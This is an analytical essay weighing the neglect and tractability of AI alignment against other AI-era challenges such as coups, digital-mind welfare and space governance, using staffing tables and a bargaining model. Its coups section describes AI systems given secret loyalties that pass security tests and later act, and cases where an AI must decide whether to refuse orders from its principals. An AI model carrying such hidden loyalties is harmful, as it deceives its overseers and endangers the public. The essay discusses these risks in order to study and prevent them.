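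For governments, staff numbers are easier to find than budgets. The 2025 lists have 75 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The UK institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million that includes contributions from companies and foundations. In the US, two federal science agencies are offering universities awards of about $1.5 million each for work on interpreting and controlling AI systems. None of these efforts was designed to address digital minds or the ownership of space.

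The last three rows of the table overlap with the others, because they divide the same effort by who pays for it.

| | People | Money per year | Basis and reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, mostly alignment | 600 to 1,200; about 1,000 is a fair central figure | $351 million from Coefficient in 2025, including security and field-building | Staff pages, with an allowance for omissions |
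| AI governance, policy and advocacy | About 500 | Unknown | Staff pages; much of this work is also against takeover |
| AI-assisted seizures of power | A few dozen, fewer full time | One public round of $4 million, plus private grants | 80,000 Hours, from knowledge of the field; could be out by a factor of two |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Fewer than 18 FTEs at three main organisations | Unknown | Staff pages; most of these people have other projects |
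| Digital minds | Tens | Unknown; at least one private fund | Assumed from a general figure; weak |
| AI for reasoning and decisions | Tens, without commercial products | Unknown | Assumed; very sensitive to definition |
| Space governance | Tens at most | Unknown | Assumed; leaves out most space lawyers |
| Philanthropy, all areas | | $565 million in 2025; up to $1.85 billion in 2026 | Sum over funders, with some double counting |
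| AI companies | 85 to a few hundred | Perhaps $85 million to a few hundred million in pay | Rough calculation from salaries |
| Governments | 135 at three agencies | Unknown | Staff pages |

These headcounts can serve as *x* in the formula *w*/*x* for the value of the next person. If 1,000 people work on alignment and 40 on AI-assisted seizures of power, the next person does more good working on seizures of power if that problem has more than 4% of alignment's weight. If it is a tenth as important as alignment and just as tractable, a newcomer can do two and a half times as much good there. The threshold drops to 2% if 2,000 people work on alignment instead of 1,000, and rises to 8% if 80 people work on seizures of power instead of 40. These thresholds are all low. The larger doubts are that far more people may be working on the small problems than the table suggests, and that there may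 be little for a newcomer to do.

### Do space lawyers and election officials count?

Judges, army officers, journalists and election officials help prevent coups, though most of them have never heard of an intelligence explosion. 80,000 Hours accepts that much of what governments, courts and universities do helps to prevent ordinary concentrations of power, but leaves this work out of its count because so little of it concerns the extreme, AI-driven kind. People in other fields also do relevant work. Economists study who gains from automation, arms-control experts know how to verify a treaty between rivals, and space lawyers have argued for decades over whether a company may own what it mines on an asteroid.

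Counting even a small part of these people's work would change the result. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people protect elections and courts in the countries that matter most for AI, and that 1% of their work also makes an AI-assisted coup less likely. That 1% equals the work of 100 full-time specialists. Adding them to the 40 actual specialists raises the threshold from 4% of alignment's weight to 14%.

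Whether to count work by people outside AI should depend on whether it would still help if AI progress were very fast. A constitutional court that can order soldiers to stand down would clearly be useful against a coup planned by an AI, at least as long as the army consists of people. An inspector who knows how to count warheads without learning their design could probably help with inspecting data centres. Other work would help much less. An economist who models job losses spread over thirty years may produce the wrong policy for losses spread over three, and a space lawyer whose clients launch satellites has no reason to ask who should own other star systems. Such people have expertise that a specialist in AI would take years to acquire, so persuading a few of them to consider rapid progress could be an easy way to enlarge the field. Until that happens, it would be wrong to count them in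 full.

Any rule for counting people in neighbouring professions has to apply to alignment as well as to the other problems. Thousands of computer scientists try to make AI products reliable because unreliable ones don't sell, and most safety papers already come from outside the dedicated organisations. If we counted neighbouring professions for coups but not for alignment, the other problems would look less neglected relative to alignment than they are.

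Engineered pandemics are also a non-alignment challenge, and they receive substantial funding if work in neighbouring fields is counted. 80,000 Hours estimates that philanthropists spend about $1 billion a year on preventing pandemics, which is more than they gave to all of AI safety in 2025, and that total spending on avoiding the worst pandemics is probably under $10 billion. These sums are small relative to the harm a pandemic can do, but far larger than $4 million. It is therefore misleading to call non-alignment challenges neglected as a group, since some have large budgets and established professions while others have almost nothing.

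### Is the work missing, or are the projects?

A field can be small because nobody has noticed a good opportunity, or because those who looked at it found nothing useful to do. In a three-month review of AI safety commissioned by Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens looked for neglected projects. He assumed that a cause's cost-effectiveness might fall in proportion to the money already in it, much as in the formula above. He still left out digital minds and AI-enabled coups, because he saw "no visible path" to solving them before transformative AI arrives and found it hard to compare their importance.

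He argued for two priorities other than alignment. One was political advocacy, on which he thought funders spend less than a tenth of what they spend on research. The other was making advanced AI go well for animals. He reasoned that even if there is an 80% chance that AI aligned with human values will treat animals well, the other 20% is a large risk, and he estimated that the topic gets under 5% of AI safety resources. Neglect alone was not enough for him. He could also name a concrete step for animals, persuading AI companies to test and train their models for concern about them, but he could not name one for digital minds.

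His standard may be too strict. A project can be worthwhile without solving the whole problem, and few alignment researchers could describe a path to solving alignment. For power concentration, at least, 80,000 Hours lists things to do. AI companies could train models to refuse illegal orders and let outsiders check the models for secret loyalties to one person. Legislators could protect whistleblowers and require companies to disclose what their systems can do. These are ordinary tasks for engineers and lawyers, and a few dozen people have probably not exhausted them.

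For now, 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. One reason is that publicity could give ideas to people who might seize power, or start a scramble in which each side tries to take power before the other does. More government oversight of AI companies might also make it easier for officials to stage a coup. Specialists also disagree about what they are trying to prevent. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of the problem, explains in *New 80k problem profile* that some mainly fear the head of an AI company and others a head of state, and that nobody yet knows how much sudden seizures matter compared with a gradual slide. On gradual disempowerment, 80,000 Hours does not claim to know what the best projects are, and mostly recommends research to clarify the problem.

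The shortage of people seems to have different causes in different areas. There are projects to work on in power concentration, but they could do harm. For the gradual loss of influence, researchers first need to work out what a project would look like, which can occupy a few good people but not hundreds.

### Who trains the next recruits?

Alignment is also growing much faster in absolute terms. Programmes that pair newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months expected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, more than the number of people in the entire field in 2025. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS, one of the best known, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety. Governance has another 15 to 20 programmes, with several hundred graduates a year. A young engineer who is good at alignment work can choose between a charity,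 a government institute and a company that pays several times as much as either.

Despite the many new recruits to alignment, organisations complain of a shortage of senior researchers who can work without supervision and guide others. They turn away able juniors because nobody has time to manage them. A junior applicant may therefore be choosing between strong competition for a place in alignment and no competition in another field.

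MacAskill describes the pipeline for many of the other areas as almost nonexistent, and compares them to AI takeover and pandemic risk around 2014. He thinks people who can make one of these areas more concrete would usually do more good than another recruit to technical safety. But there are few organisations to hire them, so he expects that for some time a few people will do the early research and found the institutions, while most of those interested build careers elsewhere and switch when there are jobs.

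## Which problems can be left to future AI, and which cannot?

On the all-or-nothing view, every problem except alignment can be left to future AI, because a misaligned superintelligence would make our other plans irrelevant and an aligned one would solve the remaining problems better than we could. A reader made a similar argument in reply to Dickens's *We won't solve non-alignment problems by doing research* (2025), but was thinking of an independent superintelligence with good values of its own. Dickens answered that almost nobody is working on that kind of alignment, and that an AI that does what people want won't fix moral problems they don't care about.

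MacAskill and Moorhouse think that some kinds of work other than alignment can wait for future AI, but not all. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, a chemist who searches for new drugs without AI today can help patients only until then. Afterwards, discoveries made with AI will far outnumber the chemist's.

Rose Hadshar and two co-authors apply the same reasoning to research on AI strategy in *Which questions can't we punt?* (2026). They focus on the period that ends soon after capacity for such research reaches 100 times its present level. They guess that this will take about five years, but think it could take anything from 18 months to 15 years. At that level, a year of the whole field's current work would take less than four days, so there is little point in answering a question today if nobody will act on the answer before then. They therefore start by assuming that questions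 about the later stages of AI development can wait, and want a specific reason for working on one now, beyond the topic being important and little studied.

The case for leaving problems to future AI also applies to alignment. If weaker AI systems can do most of the research on aligning superintelligence, much of that research can wait. People do need to make sure that the weaker systems really help and don't overwhelm them with plausible but worthless work. Applied consistently, the case for deferral favours working on problems that arise early over those that arise later, and some of these early problems have nothing to do with alignment.

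### When the problem comes before the help

Leaving a problem to future AI works only if AI that can solve it arrives before the problem does. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this condition could easily fail for seizures of power. A small group might use AI well short of superintelligence to take over a country. The group would then also control more capable systems when they arrived, so nobody else could use those systems to restore the old balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than AI takeover, because it is easier for an AI to help willing people who already hold some power than to take over on its own.

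AI that can flood public debate with persuasive falsehoods may arrive before AI that can help us govern such systems well.

Sometimes people can delay the problem instead. States could agree that nobody will send probes to settle other star systems for now, or that nobody will do so without broad approval. Society could then use superintelligence to work out how to govern settlement before it begins. This still defers the problem, but states have to negotiate the agreement before the first probe leaves.

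### Chances that will not come again

The best chance to deal with a problem may come well before the problem arises. Countries are setting norms on autonomous weapons now, and these could affect how many drones their armies build later. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and they pointed out that the last significant one had lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. That is limited evidence that new agreements would last, because for most of that time hardly anyone could have made money by claiming an asteroid or a star, so the treaty has never been tested by a strong incentive to break it. Early rules are probably worth having, but some will probably be broken once there is more to gain by breaking them.

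Institutions also take time to act, however clever their advisers are. In 2020 the US drug regulator held a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, probably partly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A superintelligent adviser could point out that people die because of this rule, but somebody would still have to change it. Treaties take years to negotiate, and politicians and company heads need time to learn enough to judge the advice they get. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare living through a tenfold acceleration of technology to living through a century of normal progress with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

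The longest delays may be in changing who is in charge. Elected leaders and chief executives usually serve for years, and replacing one can take many months. Well before superintelligence exists, voters and company boards may therefore have chosen the people who will direct it. Those people could use it for widely shared goals or for their own, and they will be much harder to remove once they have it.

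Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will benefit from breaking them. Today, nearly everyone in the United States might agree that no person or small group should be able to take complete control of the government. Once it becomes clear who stands to gain such control through AI, those people will have a reason to oppose rules that would prevent it, and more means to do so.

### Why rivals might agree to share power

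Rival countries could also make such an agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the US and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins the race to superintelligence. A country with a 20% chance of winning might be risk-averse and prefer a guaranteed 20% of all future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Both options give it the same amount on average, but a fifth of such an enormous total would already provide nearly everything its people want.

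Moorhouse gives a numerical example of the idea in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). Without a deal, the winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser keeps 1. Each side values *r* units at log₁₀(*r*), so going from 10 units to 100 adds as much value as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

For a country with a 20% chance of winning, the race has an expected value of 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.8, the same as a guaranteed 10^0.8, or about 6.3 units. The deal gives it a fifth of the resources, or 2,000 units, so it is much better off with the deal. Its stronger rival gains too. The rival's 80% chance of winning has an expected value of 3.2, the same as about 1,585 guaranteed units, and the deal gives it 8,000.

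In general, a side with probability *p* of winning will accept any guaranteed amount above 10^(4*p*). The last column of the table shows what is left to bargain over after each side gets its minimum.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it will accept | Least the weaker side will accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
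| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 | Nothing |

Both sides would accept an even split until one of them has about a 92% chance of winning the race. Once one side is certain to win, it will accept nothing less than everything, so no deal is possible. Waiting also makes a deal less valuable on average. News about the race could move the odds closer to even or further from it, but a move away from even lowers the deal's value more than an equally large move toward even raises it.

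The result depends heavily on how governments value resources. If a government values resources in direct proportion to their quantity, a 20% share is worth no more to it than a 20% chance of everything. If it wants dominance for its own sake, the share may be worth less than that chance. The model also assumes that the two sides agree on the odds, but a deal can still be possible when both are quite overconfident. If each side thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, each demands 3,981 units, and there is enough for both. If each puts its chance at 95%, each demands 6,310 units, and together they demand more than exists.

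### Could anyone enforce it?

Promising to share is much easier than keeping the promise after winning. A country that is sure it can take everything gains by breaking its promise, and sanctions or a bad reputation do little to deter it once it has no rivals.

Forethought considers a remedy in which both sides grow in step, each watching the other and retaliating against small violations. The US and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals in a similar way and used satellites to check on each other, with on-site inspections under some treaties. They also limited their defences against missiles so that both would remain vulnerable. Growing in step works only if each side can see what the other has and no single violation is decisive, but a secret advance in AI might be both hard to see and decisive.

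AI could also enforce such an agreement. Each government might hand some of its forces to AI systems that would punish a violation even by that government, or the two governments could build a joint force under AI control. Each side would then need to know what these systems would do in a crisis. That is an alignment problem, and harder than the usual one because a rival may have built the system and have reasons to hide how it would behave.

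A more modest deal could expire after a fixed period or cover only certain resources. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. But two rivals who know that a deal will soon expire may race to be in the stronger position when they renegotiate.

Any such deal is also hard to time. Both sides have most reason to sign early, before anyone has tested the technology for enforcing it. By the time that technology works, one side may be far ahead. Moorhouse is more hopeful than not that a deal would be possible. This seems optimistic for a permanent division of all future resources, but less so for limited promises that inspectors can check. A promise that might not hold can still be worth making, because two risk-averse rivals gain from any chance that it does, as long as neither weakens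 itself by relying on it.

People might also agree too early to something they later regret. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the nation's wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Private citizens could make the same mistake with claims to resources in space. Moorhouse suggests limiting how much of a future claim anyone can trade away, perhaps to 10%, and letting a court or a trusted AI cancel deals that were clearly foolish when people made them.

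### Early work can change the help we get

Even when AI will eventually solve a problem, people can affect how soon it helps. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting good data on a problem, defining its questions clearly and building tools around existing models, so that AI becomes useful for it a few months sooner. If AI multiplies research capacity by 100, each month gained is worth more than eight years of work at the present rate. Hadshar and colleagues exempt this kind of work from their rule. *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* proposes, for example, tests of how well AI does research on the largest strategic questions.

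AI's help also has to reach the people who make decisions. In 2025, British and American officials in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best AI models available to the public. Governments can change their purchasing rules and train staff before a crisis, but they can't make officials listen to good advice. Officials could already get better advice by consulting impartial experts, but they often choose advisers for loyalty or shared ideology. So they might also ignore advice from a superintelligent AI.

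If only a few company heads or officials can consult superintelligence, other people will find it hard to hold them to account. But if everyone can, someone may ask it for help making a biological weapon. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour wide access with restrictions on particular kinds of dangerous knowledge.

The character of an AI adviser could matter as much as its intelligence. A flattering adviser would confirm a politician's opinions, while another might question them and refuse to help the politician gain power at the public's expense. Suppose a developer tells an AI to respect the US Constitution and also to follow the president's orders. The developer then has to decide what the AI should do if an order may be unconstitutional, and how sure it must be before it refuses. We can't simply leave this decision to superintelligence, because what the developer decides will help determine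 how the superintelligence behaves.

Dickens takes this point further in *Pausing AI is the best answer to post-alignment problems* (2026). He thinks an aligned superintelligence would either have fixed values or be corrigible, meaning people could correct and redirect it. If its values are fixed, its developers must answer the relevant moral questions before building it. If it is corrigible, the first person to control it could use it to take over the world, and if many people control it, some will use it to do great harm. He accepts that there may be a middle ground but thinks nobody is close to finding it.

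The middle ground may be easier to reach than he suggests. A system could accept correction from its developers on most matters and still refuse to help anyone seize a country. But somebody would have to decide what it should refuse, and make it hard for the developers to remove the refusals secretly. So people still can't leave every other problem until alignment is solved.

### What to prepare for now

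Most of the challenges include some questions that can wait and others that can't. In the table below, the middle column draws mainly on MacAskill and Moorhouse, and the right-hand column mainly on Hadshar and colleagues.

| Challenge | Prepare now | Can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Seizures of power | Limits on what anyone can do with powerful AI, while most people still support them | Defences against coups that would need much stronger AI |
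| Damage to public reasoning | Tools for checking claims, and getting officials used to them | Little, because the damage may start early |
| New weapons | Norms on autonomous weapons; protection against engineered diseases | Nanotechnology |
| Digital minds | Provisional protections; early decisions that would be hard to reverse | Exactly how companies should respond to what AI systems report about themselves |
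| Space | A temporary ban on settling other stars; the current treaty talks | How to divide the galaxies |
| AI character | What an AI should refuse to do for powerful people | A complete account of what is good |
| Alignment | Weaker systems that researchers can trust to help them | Much of the work aimed directly at superintelligence |

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that work on technology for reshaping human preferences can also wait, since they expect the technology to come late. They would still like a few people to understand it and nanotechnology, in case either affects the other challenges. Hadshar and her co-authors likewise recommend a small amount of work on questions that seem safe to postpone, because that judgement may be wrong.

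The two groups disagree most about space. MacAskill lists deep-space governance as a priority in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, along with a system of rights for AI. Hadshar and her co-authors expect states to divide up space only after they can get far better advice from AI, so they would postpone most of the work on it, though they see some value in building support for particular ideas early. A temporary ban on settlement should suit both groups. It doesn't require a theory of how to divide space fairly, and it could prevent a permanent mistake if settlement starts earlier than expected. Writing a detailed property law for other stars is much harder to justify today.

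Whether we can leave the problem of digital minds to future AI depends on when such minds might exist and how many there might be. If companies could soon create them in huge numbers, early customs might become hard to change. If not, we can leave most of the detailed questions until we understand them better. A provisional rule against obvious cruelty would be useful in both cases. Hadshar and her co-authors are unsure whether AI will make biological weapons a severe danger in the early period, but protection against pandemics takes a long time to build, which is a reason to start before we know.

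### Is there enough time to make progress?

Some problems may need early work but be too hard to solve in time. Dickens argues this in an essay now titled *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*. He compares AI welfare, moral error and similar problems to philosophical questions on which people have made little progress in 300 years, and he doesn't expect much more progress in the next ten years. He also thinks that failing to solve even one of these many problems could be catastrophic. If so, solving one achieves little unless we solve the others too.

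Whether it is right depends on how much of the future's value a single failure would destroy. In the earlier example with ten separate problems, solving one raised the value of the future by a quarter even if the other nine remained. If any one failure destroyed nearly everything, solving one problem while others remained would be almost useless. But that is hard to believe of every problem on his list. A world that prevents dictatorship but treats digital minds badly would be much worse than it could be, though still better than a dictatorship that also treats them badly.

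In his review for Rethink Priorities, Dickens judged that there is no visible path to solving these problems in time. He reasoned that if transformative AI can help solve them, there is little benefit in working on them now, and if it can't, we have little hope of finishing before it arrives. He noted that this reasoning would fail if we had enough time to make progress but not enough to delay starting. He thought this unlikely because timelines would have to fall within a narrow range, but he said he had not given it much thought and was quite uncertain about leaving these problems aside.

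The range looks wider when we consider each problem separately. A law protecting whistleblowers at AI companies might pass within two years, while a theory of consciousness could take far longer than we have. The dilemma also leaves out work that makes AI's later help come sooner or reach more people, which is useful because AI will solve the problem.

Dickens is less hostile to preparation in general than his essay's title may suggest. He would prefer to pause the development of the most advanced AI, which would give people more time for every problem. He doubts that we could leave the philosophical problems to AI without a pause. Developers can't easily train a system to do excellent philosophy when experts can't agree on whether Kant was better than Hume, and AI will probably become good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy. Even correct answers might change nothing. He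 observes that nearly all moral philosophers condemn factory farming, yet it continues.

One reader objected that human-level AI can solve any problem people can. That may be true, but an AI could become able to solve a moral problem only after people had made a permanent mistake. Another reader, who was researching concentration of power, agreed that a pause would be good but didn't know how to help bring one about, whereas they knew of some steps that might reduce inequality. That seems a reasonable way to choose what to work on. Dickens doubts that a pause is achievable and accepts that advocating one might not be the most cost-effective option. Most people also care little about AI welfare, so they might not spend the extra time from a pause on it.

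In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill accepts that the whole case for this kind of work depends on whether there are convincing things to do. This is the right test, and a law or a company policy can pass it more easily than a research agenda on the nature of the good.

### What could someone have done in 1925?

People can also prepare carefully and miss most of what is coming. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years, starting in 1925. In their version, scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts around seven months, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum over Cuba. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the participants had been forced to decide within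 24 hours, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

Someone in 1925 could not have written a useful policy on nuclear weapons or the internet. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that many of the main challenges of the century that followed were far from foreseeable, even to someone who tried hard to predict them. They think the same may be true of most technology from an intelligence explosion, and that new ideas are even harder to predict. A breakthrough in ethics or the study of consciousness could overturn much of what we now believe about the other challenges.

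Some preparation in 1925 would still have been useful. That June, governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. Biology was still far from making bacteriological weapons as dangerous as they later became. Italy broke the ban in Ethiopia ten years later, but the Protocol is still in force and later treaties built on it. Governments could draft it without foreseeing genetic engineering, because they only needed to recognise a type of weapon that would probably get worse.

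MacAskill and Moorhouse propose preparing for dangers that nobody can recognise yet by improving how people make decisions in general. A government that learns quickly and has good forecasters will handle an unexpected invention better. They suggest building AI tools that check arguments and predict the effects of policies, and making sure that public servants can use them. They also want more leaders to take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously beforehand, because if each advance looks modest by itself, officials may never agree that anything serious is happening.

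This is a good answer to the objection from ignorance, but it has drawbacks. A tool that helps a parliament coordinate can also help conspirators, as Hadshar and colleagues warn. Companies will also build many useful tools without donors, because customers will pay for accurate forecasts and reliable advice. Extra money will probably do more good where customers are few or slow to buy, for example when a ministry needs a system secure enough for classified work and has no time to arrange one during an emergency.

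## What has early work on these problems achieved?

Dickens expects research on these problems to achieve little in the time available, and MacAskill accepts that the case for it depends on finding convincing things to do. A few small organisations have now worked on these problems long enough that we can check both views against some results.

Work on these problems can produce outputs, such as papers, courses and fellowships, and outcomes, which are changes in what other people do. For example, a company might write a new rule, an engineer might change a design, or a government might make a different decision. Outputs are much easier to produce. Forethought's *Our research* lists 83, which is a lot for such a small organisation, but a government could ignore them all. An outcome is better evidence that a problem is tractable, as long as it would not have happened anyway.

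### Rules against helping someone seize power

In April 2025 Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Anyone who plans a coup today needs help from soldiers and officials, who may refuse. The report describes how AI could remove the need for their help. Leaders could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into military robots that would pass security tests and then carry out a coup once the army had deployed them. A few senior people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion and cyberattacks until they were strong enough to take over.

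Like 80,000 Hours, the paper recommended that AI companies adopt rules against such uses and check for secret loyalties. It also recommended that companies share their best systems with several parties, and that governments set principles for their own use of AI and buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

This work cost little. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives a baseline budget for 2026 of $4.1 million for about 13 full-time-equivalent staff, or roughly $320,000 each. At that rate, the report would have cost less than $1 million even if all three authors had spent a full year on it.

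Nine months later, in January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a document describing how it wants them to behave. It includes a short list of things Claude must never do, one of which is to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic asks. The reasoning is similar to that of the coups report. People who grabbed power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and Claude should think of itself as one of those others.

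Other companies have done less, at least in public. The red-line principles in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rule out using its models for persecution, mass surveillance, undermining human autonomy or eroding participation in civic processes. A coup would probably involve several of these, but the principles do not mention coups. OpenAI is also wary of letting models judge such things for themselves. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on what is good for society would require the company to adjudicate morality at a very broad level. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) found no detailed specification of any kind from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

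Forethought's coups report probably deserves some of the credit for Anthropic's rule. Forethought says it advises staff at leading AI companies on the risks it has described, and its fundraiser mentions some advice on model specifications. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Anthropic's constitution, said in a testimonial for Forethought that he was especially excited about the coups report. But Holden Karnofsky, who also helped write the constitution, was writing about power imbalances years before the report came out. Anthropic might well have written a similar rule without Forethought, perhaps later or in vaguer terms. If the report did contribute, that would be a very good result for less than $1 million.

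The rule applies to Anthropic's general-access models, but the company says that some models it trains for specialised uses don't fully fit the constitution. It also isn't obvious what obeying the rule would require. In *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, Davidson (2026) imagines a general who commands an army of autonomous vehicles through an AI system. He tells the AI that foreign agents have compromised the government, and orders it to secure the Capitol and the White House. Refusing seems right. But the general then produces a genuine memorandum from the Justice Department office whose legal opinions bind the executive branch, and it concludes that the deployment is lawful. If the AI thinks the legal reasoning is bad, it has to choose between possibly helping with a coup and putting its own reading of the law above that of the proper authority.

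In another of Davidson's cases, the order is legal. Thousands of officers each command part of an automated army, and the AI receives an authenticated order to connect the whole army to a single terminal. Anyone holding that terminal, even a thief, could then command all of it. Davidson offers no solutions. In the eighteen months since he and his co-authors asked companies for rules against coups, getting a rule has proved easier than specifying what it should mean.

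Companies may also be unable to enforce their rules against the most dangerous users. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that government contracts often forbid the company to keep any data, so it can't see how officials use its models. This matters a great deal if heads of government are the main danger. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a forum user called nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and is aligned. Most of that risk involves a head of government. The routes that involve only a company leader are less likely, at about 8% in total, mainly because that person would have to overcome their own government. Nonplus admits that these are largely gut estimates. One of the two largest routes is an autocracy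 overtaking the democracies in AI, which rules at American companies would do little to prevent.

### Welfare measures and the reaction to them

Research on AI welfare has also changed what a company does, and this link is easier to trace. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that some AI systems might realistically be conscious, or have interests of their own, in the near future. They asked companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for evidence of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for treating them with appropriate concern. Kyle Fish, a co-author, had recently joined Anthropic to work on the subject.

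Anthropic announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025. That August it gave two of its Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users. In November it promised to preserve the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them.

Anthropic probably would not have let Claude end abusive conversations, or preserved the weights of retired models, so early if nobody had worked on model welfare. Both measures are probably cheap, although Anthropic has not said what they cost. Nobody can tell whether they have done any good, since ending an abusive conversation spares Claude no distress if it has no experiences. Preserving the weights is easier to defend, because it leaves a chance to put things right if we later learn that retiring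 a model wronged it.

The measures have not spread far either. In an interview recorded in February 2026 (Wiblin 2026), MacAskill said he expected AI rights and welfare to become mainstream within five years, but he thought almost no one was taking them seriously yet.

Some people did take the subject seriously enough to oppose it. In an August 2025 essay, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, called research on model welfare premature and dangerous. He feared people would come to believe AI systems are conscious and campaign for their rights. A bill introduced in Ohio that year would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood, marriage and owning property. In October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists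 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*.

The dates only partly support the idea that the researchers provoked all this. Idaho passed a law against AI personhood in 2022, and Utah did so early in 2024, before *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* appeared. Both laws also deny personhood to animals and to parts of the natural environment, so the legislators were not thinking mainly about chatbots. Suleyman was clearly responding to welfare research. The Ohio bill's ban on marriage to AI systems suggests that its sponsors were at least as worried about people falling in love with their chatbots.

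A law against AI personhood need not rule out protecting AI systems from cruelty, since most countries protect animals from it without treating them as legal persons. Such a law could do more damage to another of MacAskill's ideas, paying AI systems to reveal that they are misaligned. He already sees it as a problem that an AI can't go to court to enforce a promise of payment, and a ban on AI property would make the promise even harder to believe. If welfare advocates did speed up even one such law, they may have set back a measure against AI takeover.

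### Machines that forecast

Forethought's Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (March 2025) for speeding up AI tools for judgement and coordination, partly by making them easier to adopt and securing computing power for the most important research. Forethought reports that the paper informed a call for fellows by the Future of Life Foundation, and that its research led Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, to create a venture fund for AI safety.

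AI systems have since become much better at forecasting. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that they took the top two places in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. A stricter comparison sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

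People who wanted better forecasting tools have therefore got much of what they wanted, but probably not because of their advocacy. The forecasting bots run on general-purpose language models, which improved enormously over the same period for commercial reasons. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt had conceded that background progress in AI limits the gains from working on a particular tool, though they thought even a small speed-up could be decisive. To credit such targeted work with the improvement, we would need to know how much worse the bots would have been without it.

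Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also wanted more than accurate forecasts. Tournaments need questions that can be settled within months, such as whether a bill will pass by a given date, so they can't score a forecast of whether a policy on digital minds will look wise in fifty years. Bots that forecast better than officials are also much easier to find than officials who made a better decision about advanced AI because of a bot. Making the tools easier to adopt now looks like the more useful half of Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's advice.

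### Papers about space, and a conference in 2027

Work on space governance has produced interesting papers, but nobody has traced a decision to them. In a paper for Forethought, Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse asked whether the first country or company to expand into space could shut everyone else out. It might occupy the best orbits and sites on the Moon, or shoot down its rivals' rockets at launch. They think there is roughly an 85% chance that the leader would gain a big advantage from which rivals could recover, and a 5% chance that growth in space would let it dominate them outright.

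A result like this can be useful even if no government reads it. If rivals could usually catch up, there is less reason to hurry, and a funder might sensibly spend the money elsewhere. But under MacAskill and Moorhouse's threshold of 0.1% of expected value, a danger with a 5% probability still counts as a grand challenge if preventing it would save at least 2% of the future's value.

Other papers would be less useful to diplomats. Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor propose that every probe leaving the solar system should carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", which would enforce a narrow universal code in any colony the probe founds and copy itself into every probe that colony sends out. They acknowledge drawbacks, including pervasive surveillance and the chance that identical nightwatchmen would all fail in the same way.

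UNISPACE IV, the UN conference on outer space expected around 2027, is a chance to find out whether people outside this field will take up any of these ideas. The literature on rapid AI progress has not influenced the preparations. A UN working group has been discussing the law on mining and other uses of space resources since 2021, with lunar ice and asteroids in mind. It began four years before MacAskill and Moorhouse urged people to start early on a legal framework for property claims in space.

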